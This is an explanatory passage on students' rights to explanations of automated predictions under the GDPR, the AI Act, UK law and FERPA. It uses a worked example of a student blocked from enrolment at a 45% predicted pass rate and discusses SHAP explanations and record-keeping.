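In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people subject to automated decisions have a right to an explanation. The GDPR entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved", which means the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and it must show which of their data the system used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is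 enough. An organisation can't avoid this duty by arguing that its model is too complicated.

For profiling like the credit agency's, the Court suggested that it might be enough to give a counterfactual explanation, which tells the person how far different data would have changed the result. Counterfactuals about past weeks make poor advice, but they are well suited to a student contesting a decision, who wants to know what would have changed it.

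The credit agency also argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court held that an organisation making this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. A college therefore can't refuse to explain a prediction just because its vendor keeps the model confidential. The same procedure applies to other people's data, including the student records used as background data for computing SHAP values. The college can usually avoid that problem by giving class averages instead.

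### The UK and the United States

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened its rules on automated decisions. Organisations can now make significant automated decisions in more circumstances, except where they use sensitive data. They must still inform the person and give them a way to respond, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. A decision counts as automated if no human was meaningfully involved. UK courts may take the Austrian judgment into account but don't have to follow it.

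US federal law gives people no general right to an explanation of an automated decision. The main federal law on student records, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act, applies to institutions that receive funding from the Department of Education. It lets students inspect their education records, ask for corrections to inaccurate or misleading ones, and have a hearing if the college refuses to make them. A stored flag that names a student probably counts as an education record, but the college doesn't have to create an explanation if none exists. State laws may add rights.

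### Three uses of the same flag

The table shows how EU law would apply to three uses of the example student's prediction, assuming that the Commission's draft guidelines are right and the high-risk duties have taken effect.

| | Private dashboard hint | Flag that prompts a tutor's call | Flag that blocks enrolment or funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk under the AI Act? | Probably not | Probably not | Yes, in most cases |
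| Automated decision under the GDPR? | No, the effect is too small | No, if the tutor decides what to do | Yes, if staff simply follow the score |
| What the college must disclose unasked | What data it uses and why | The same, and who receives the data | Also the logic and consequences of any automated decision |
| What it must disclose on request | The student's data, including the prediction | The same | Also an explanation of the decision |
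| What the student can contest | Wrong data, and possibly the profiling itself | The same | Also the decision |

A prediction about a student is personal data, so students can ask to see the predicted probability, such as 45%, even if the dashboard shows only a hint like "two more quizzes open on Monday". They can also have wrong data corrected. If the college's legal basis is its public duties or legitimate interests, they can object to the profiling. If a chatbot delivers the hint, the AI Act requires that students know they are dealing with an AI system.

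**The tutor's call.** The student has the same rights here, but there is no decision to overturn. This changes if the flag controls access to something scarce. Suppose a college automatically gives its 30 tutoring places to the 30 students with the lowest scores. A student who wasn't flagged, missed out on a place and then failed could argue that the software made a significant decision about them too.

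Suppose the college bars anyone with less than a 50% chance of passing from enrolling in the next course. The example student can contest the decision, give their side and ask for a person to review it. They can also complain to the data protection authority or go to court. Eduverse notes that, for a high-risk system, they can also complain to the market surveillance authority, which enforces the AI Act.

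The student has several possible grounds for a challenge. The data may be wrong. If the student handed in four quizzes on paper while the platform was down, the correct count is seven out of ten, not three. Correcting the count raises the prediction from 45% to 80% and removes the reason for the block. The student could also argue that the model makes more mistakes about students from their group, which the college can answer only if it has compared error rates between groups.

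The rule itself may be unreasonable. Nearly half of past students with a similar score passed, so the rule would block many students who would otherwise pass. A clear explanation helps the student see what is wrong with such a rule, but it doesn't make the rule fair.

### Whether SHAP scores would be enough

If the college answered the blocked student with a list of SHAP scores (quizzes −1.2, regularity −0.2, videos +0.2), that answer almost certainly wouldn't satisfy either law, although the Court has not ruled on SHAP.

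Few students would know that the numbers are in log-odds or that they compare the student with the class average. The list leaves out the 50% rule, so students can't tell from it why the score led to a block. It also omits what the registrar did, although Article 86 requires the college to explain the AI system's role in the procedure. For a network with 420 inputs, a full list would be as hard to follow as the formulas the Court rejected, while a list of the top five would leave out most of the data used.

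The scores also have to be faithful, because the explanation must describe what the system actually did. A college can't show that its explanations do this if it has never tested them.

SHAP scores can still help staff write a proper explanation, such as this one:

> You can't enrol in the next course because our software estimated your chance of passing this one at 45%, and we require at least 50%. No member of staff has reviewed this decision. The software used three things from weeks 1 to 5: how many quizzes you attempted (3 of 10), how regularly you studied, and how many of the videos you watched (80%). The number of quizzes lowered your estimate the most. If you had attempted four, your estimate would have been 55% and you could have enrolled. If any of this is wrong, or you want someone to review the decision, you can reply to this message. The reviewer can overturn the decision.

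The statement about four quizzes comes from rerunning the model, not from the SHAP scores. A college with a black-box model can run the same check.

### Records needed to answer a challenge

In the Austrian case, an expert appointed by the national court listed what the agency would have to disclose before anyone could check its explanation. The list included the customer's data, the formula, the value assigned to each factor, and scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Court didn't accept a formula as an explanation, but a college needs to keep this kind of detail in case a regulator or judge asks for it.

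| Record | What to save | For the example student |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The model file, its training years, the threshold and the dates of use | The three weights and the constant, with a threshold of 50% |
| Data used | The feature values on the day and the log entries behind them | 3 of 10 quizzes, regularity 0.4, 80% of videos |
| Prediction | The score, the date and the outcome it refers to | 45% chance of passing the course, end of week 5 |
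| Explanation | The method, its settings, the raw output and the exact text sent | SHAP against the whole class, and the message above |
| Human decision | Who decided, what they looked at, what they chose and why | "Registrar applied the rule without further review" |

The college has to save these records when it makes the prediction, because it may later retrain the model and the platform may change old log entries. An explanation generated months afterwards could then describe a different model or different data. If a vendor runs the system, the contract should guarantee access to old versions.

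The entry for the human decision should be accurate, even when it is embarrassing. The one in the table shows that nobody reviewed the case, so Article 22 applies. Staff should also record when they overrule a flag, because those cases are the best evidence that their review is real.

The AI Act will require colleges to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. An appeal can easily take longer, so colleges should keep the records until the student can no longer appeal, and then delete them. With the saved model and data, a reviewer of the example student's case can change the quiz count from three to seven, rerun the prediction and check the 80% figure.
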